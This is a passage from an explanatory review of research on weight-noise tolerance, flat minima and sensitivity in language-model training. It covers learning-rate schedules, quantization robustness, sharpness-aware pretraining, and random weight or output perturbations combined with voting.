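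Later in training, the width of the valley depended mainly on batch size, with batches of about 0.5 million tokens giving wider valleys than batches of 7.8 million. The same study's theory explains this as a trade-off between width and depth. The random variation in each training step grows with the learning rate divided by the batch size. This variation pushes the weights towards wide valleys, so reducing it lets them settle deeper, at a lower loss. Cutting the learning rate should therefore have a similar effect to enlarging the batches, and in the study's experiments it did give similar losses. If this account is right, the same change that lowers test loss at the end of pre-training also reduces noise tolerance.

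### Runs that all end at zero

The controlled runs of Springer and colleagues seem to contradict this explanation. Every run started from the same peak learning rate and decayed it to zero, so a difference in the final learning rate can't explain why the longer runs produced more fragile models.

The length of the learning-rate decline might explain the difference between the runs. They used a cosine schedule, which lowers the learning rate gradually over the whole run after the warm-up. The rate is below a tenth of its peak for about the last 18% of training, which is 0.7 billion tokens in the shortest run and 24 billion in the longest. The weights therefore had much more time to move into sharp regions in the longer runs.

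In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) provide some support for this. They trained models with 60 million weights on 192 billion tokens and varied only the length of the final decline. A decline over the last 20% of training gave the lowest test loss, but the models that best kept their abilities during fine-tuning had the shortest decline tested, 5%.

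More direct evidence comes from rounding. Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, trained models with 160 million weights on 10 to 100 billion tokens, then rounded the weights to 4 bits. When the learning rate was held constant and then cut at the end, rounding did about the same damage however long the run had been. With a cosine schedule, the damage grew with the number of tokens, as in earlier studies that attributed it to the amount of data. The peak learning rate affected the damage more than the length of the run did. In a similar comparison with 70 million weights, the damage still grew under the constant-then-cut schedule, but more slowly than under the cosine schedule.

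The findings of Springer and Rofin are therefore compatible. Longer training doesn't have to make a model much more fragile, but it can when the learning rate declines over the whole run from a fixed peak. Training length may still have some direct effect, since Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues saw the damage from rounding rise slightly even while the learning rate was constant. Their test also differs from the one with Gaussian noise, because their rounding method, GPTQ, adapts to each group of weights and chooses rounded values that keep a layer's outputs close to the originals. The resulting errors aren't random and don't have a fixed size.

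### Rounding the weights of large models

Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues also rounded hundreds of intermediate versions of open models with up to 32 billion weights. In SmolLM3, the damage from rounding to 4 bits rose early in training, stayed roughly constant for about 10 trillion tokens and then climbed steeply when the learning rate fell. The OLMo 2 models, whose learning rate first followed a cosine schedule, became more fragile gradually and then much faster during a final steep cut in the rate. In one model, the damage rose sharply after a brief spike in the loss, for reasons the researchers could not identify.

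The researchers measured the Hessian while training their own 160-million-weight model. Its trace, which determines the damage from small random noise, was stable while the learning rate was constant and rose abruptly when the rate fell. Its largest eigenvalue had already increased early in the constant-rate phase, so it was a less reliable sign of fragility.

Training with a higher peak learning rate made language models more tolerant of weight rounding, even when their test loss was about the same as that of models trained with a lower rate. Rounding moved their weights further but raised their loss less, because the minimum they had reached was wider.

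Another way to gain tolerance is to keep the learning rate constant, instead of cutting it, and average several recent versions of the weights. The averaged model had a higher test loss at full precision than models whose learning rate was cut, but a lower loss than all of them after rounding to 3 bits.

### Pre-training for flatness

Watts and colleagues tested whether training a model to tolerate noise in its weights helps it keep its abilities after fine-tuning. The damage from fine-tuning depends on how far the weights move and on the curvature of the loss in the direction they move. That direction is unknown during pre-training, so the researchers used sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), hoping to lower the curvature in many directions at once.

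Researchers pre-trained models with 20 to 150 million weights on up to 192 billion tokens, using either sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) or the standard optimiser AdamW, and then fine-tuned them on five datasets. For a fair comparison, they measured the rise in pre-training loss when both models had reached the same loss on the new task. After fine-tuning on code, the pre-training loss had risen by about 0.5 in a 60-million-weight model trained with AdamW and by 0.1 in the corresponding SAM model.

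The SAM models degraded less even when Watts and colleagues compared models with equal test loss. They made this comparison because the SAM models had a similar or slightly higher test loss before fine-tuning, which could mean that SAM merely trains more slowly and stops before the weights become fragile.

Because SAM requires extra compute, they also tried using it only near the end of training. They took a version of OLMo-2-1B already trained on 4 trillion tokens and continued for 50 billion more, with either SAM or the standard method. Compared with the standard method, SAM reduced the loss of general abilities by 31% after fine-tuning on mathematics and by 40% after rounding the weights to 4 bits.

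These experiments change the training method directly, so they are better evidence of cause and effect than comparisons of published models. As in the experiments on image classifiers, though, SAM may also change something other than flatness. In these language models, SAM did not lower test loss, as the flat-minimum hypothesis predicts, but it helped them keep a low loss when their weights changed.

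### How often random noise improves a large model

All of these studies measure how much damage a change to the weights does. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, instead count how often random noise makes a model better at a task. Their solution density is

δ(m) = P[s(w + ε) ≥ s(w) + m]

where s is the model's score on the task, ε is Gaussian noise and m is the required improvement. If a model scores 60% and 30 of 1,000 noisy copies score at least 65%, the solution density for an improvement of five points is 0.03.

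Researchers added noise with σ = 0.001 to Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights. Solution density, the share of noisy copies that improved by at least a required amount, rose steadily with model size for every amount they tested. Most noisy copies of the smallest models did worse than the original at tasks such as school mathematics, while many copies of the largest models did better. The same σ produces a longer perturbation in a larger model, with a length of about 22 for 0.5 billion weights and 180 for 32 billion, so smaller perturbations don't explain the larger models' results.

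Gan and Isola ranked 500 noisy copies on seven tasks, including mathematics, programming and chemistry. The copies that improved most on one task tended to do worse on others, and the rankings for different tasks became less alike as models grew.

Gan and Isola turned this into a training method called RandOpt. It makes up to 5,000 noisy copies of the model, keeps the 50 that do best on a small sample of the task, and combines their answers by vote. Its accuracy was competitive with that of standard methods that adjust the weights step by step. They acknowledge that some of the improvement comes from formatting answers correctly rather than from better reasoning.

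### Matching the gains without changing the weights

Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced these gains but doubt that they reveal anything special about the nearby weights. Adding noise to a single block of layers was enough to produce much of the improvement. They then left the weights unchanged and gave each copy a fixed list of random numbers, one for every token in the vocabulary, to add to its output scores. One copy might always slightly favour "so" over "therefore". Selection and voting worked as before.

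The table shows accuracy for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct. The last two methods leave the weights unchanged, and "sampling and voting" takes random answers from the original model without selecting any copies.

| Task | Original model | Noise in the weights | Sampling and voting | Noise in the output scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, number puzzles | 66.6% | 91.7% | 92.1% | 90.7% |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 87.5% | 89.8% | 89.4% | 91.9% |
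| MATH-500, harder mathematics | 63.3% | 80.7% | 77.7% | 81.3% |
| OlympiadBench, competition problems | 38.0% | 48.3% | 49.8% | 52.5% |
| MBPP, programming | 64.3% | 76.1% | 74.4% | 73.2% |

The method that adds noise to the weights chose from 5,000 copies, while the method that adds noise to the output scores chose from 1,000. When both methods used 1,000 copies on MATH-500, adding noise to the weights reached 74.7%. Across 28 combinations of model and task, with 5,000 copies for each method, the two were statistically indistinguishable in 22, and each was better in three.

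For strong models, most of the gain therefore seems to come from producing varied answers and voting on them. Selection matters more for weak models, where many copies are poor. Dufour and colleagues conclude that these gains don't require useful structure near the weights, but they don't rule out such structure. Their results mainly concern voting, whereas solution density measures single copies without a vote. The growth of solution density with model size still needs an explanation.

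Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) argue in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models* that a pre-trained model already has the abilities needed for many tasks, and that a small change is enough to bring them out. For behaviours such as answering in another language, they trained one vector per layer and added it to the model's activations for every input. They then rescaled and rotated these vectors to see how far they could change before half the benefit disappeared.

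If a wide range of pushes works, random noise should be more likely to hit one by chance. The evidence loosely fits this. Gröger and colleagues made 300 noisy copies for each combination of model and behaviour, selected the best 20, and checked whether any still showed an improvement on new examples. In the eight models where the search succeeded, the width of the range had a rank correlation of 0.43 with the share of successful copies. The search succeeded for none of the behaviours with the narrowest quarter of ranges. It succeeded for only 17% of those with the widest, so width can't be the only factor. This account is compatible with that of Dufour and colleagues, since noise in the output scores is also a small push to an unchanged model.

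### Why solution density is not noise tolerance

Solution density is the share of a model's perturbed copies that improve by a given amount. Unlike average-case and worst-case sharpness, it ignores how much the other copies get worse. Suppose noise lowers one model's score by 20 points half the time and raises it by five points the other half. Its solution density for a five-point improvement is 0.5, even though noise lowers its score by 7.5 points on average. A model whose score never changes under noise is perfectly tolerant but has a solution density of zero.

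Gan and Isola found both kinds of zero density in a small experiment with networks that continue simple curves. Adding noise to the weights of an untrained network hardly changed its predictions, so no noisy copy came close to a good solution. A network trained only on straight lines predicted them almost perfectly, so noise could not improve it. Only a network trained on many types of curve had noisy copies that were clearly better at straight lines than the original.

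The two quantities also depend on different objectives. Pre-training lowers the loss on general text, while solution density uses the score on a particular task, and the pre-trained weights need not be optimal for that task. The Qwen2.5 results therefore don't show that larger models tolerate more noise in the sense used elsewhere, or that noise tolerance explains why they generalise better.

### Nearly the same loss, different predictions

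A change in the weights can also alter a model's behaviour without visibly affecting its loss. In *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) copied a model with 77 million weights partway through pre-training and added a perturbation of size 10⁻⁵ to the copy's weights. They continued training both versions on identical batches. Like the earlier experiment by Kwok and colleagues, this experiment measures how sensitive the course of training is, not how well a finished model withstands noise.

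When the change was made at step 2,000 of 5,000, the two versions disagreed on the most likely next token in 35.7% of cases after 200 more steps. Fewer than 1% of the texts they generated were identical, yet their validation losses were nearly the same. On a test of everyday physical reasoning, 28 of 200 answers changed, but accuracy stayed at exactly 56% because as many became right as became wrong.

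The loss barely reflects such differences because many of them occur where the model gives its top tokens nearly equal probabilities. If two tokens have probabilities of 31% and 30%, a tiny change can reverse their order but hardly affects the loss. The differences accumulate in generated text because each token depends on the ones before it. A measure of noise tolerance based on the loss would show almost no difference between the two versions, while one based on predictions, like that of Rofin and colleagues, would show a large difference.

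Step 2,000 was the most sensitive of the ten points Liu and colleagues examined. The change made there led to about 27% disagreement after 1,000 further steps, while the same change at step 4,000 led to only 1% to 1.5%. Runs from other random seeds also had sensitive and stable periods, but at different times. In a version of OLMo with about 1.5 billion weights, the disagreement after 1,000 steps was 2.3% and the losses differed by only 0.0002, but more than a third of the generated texts differed.
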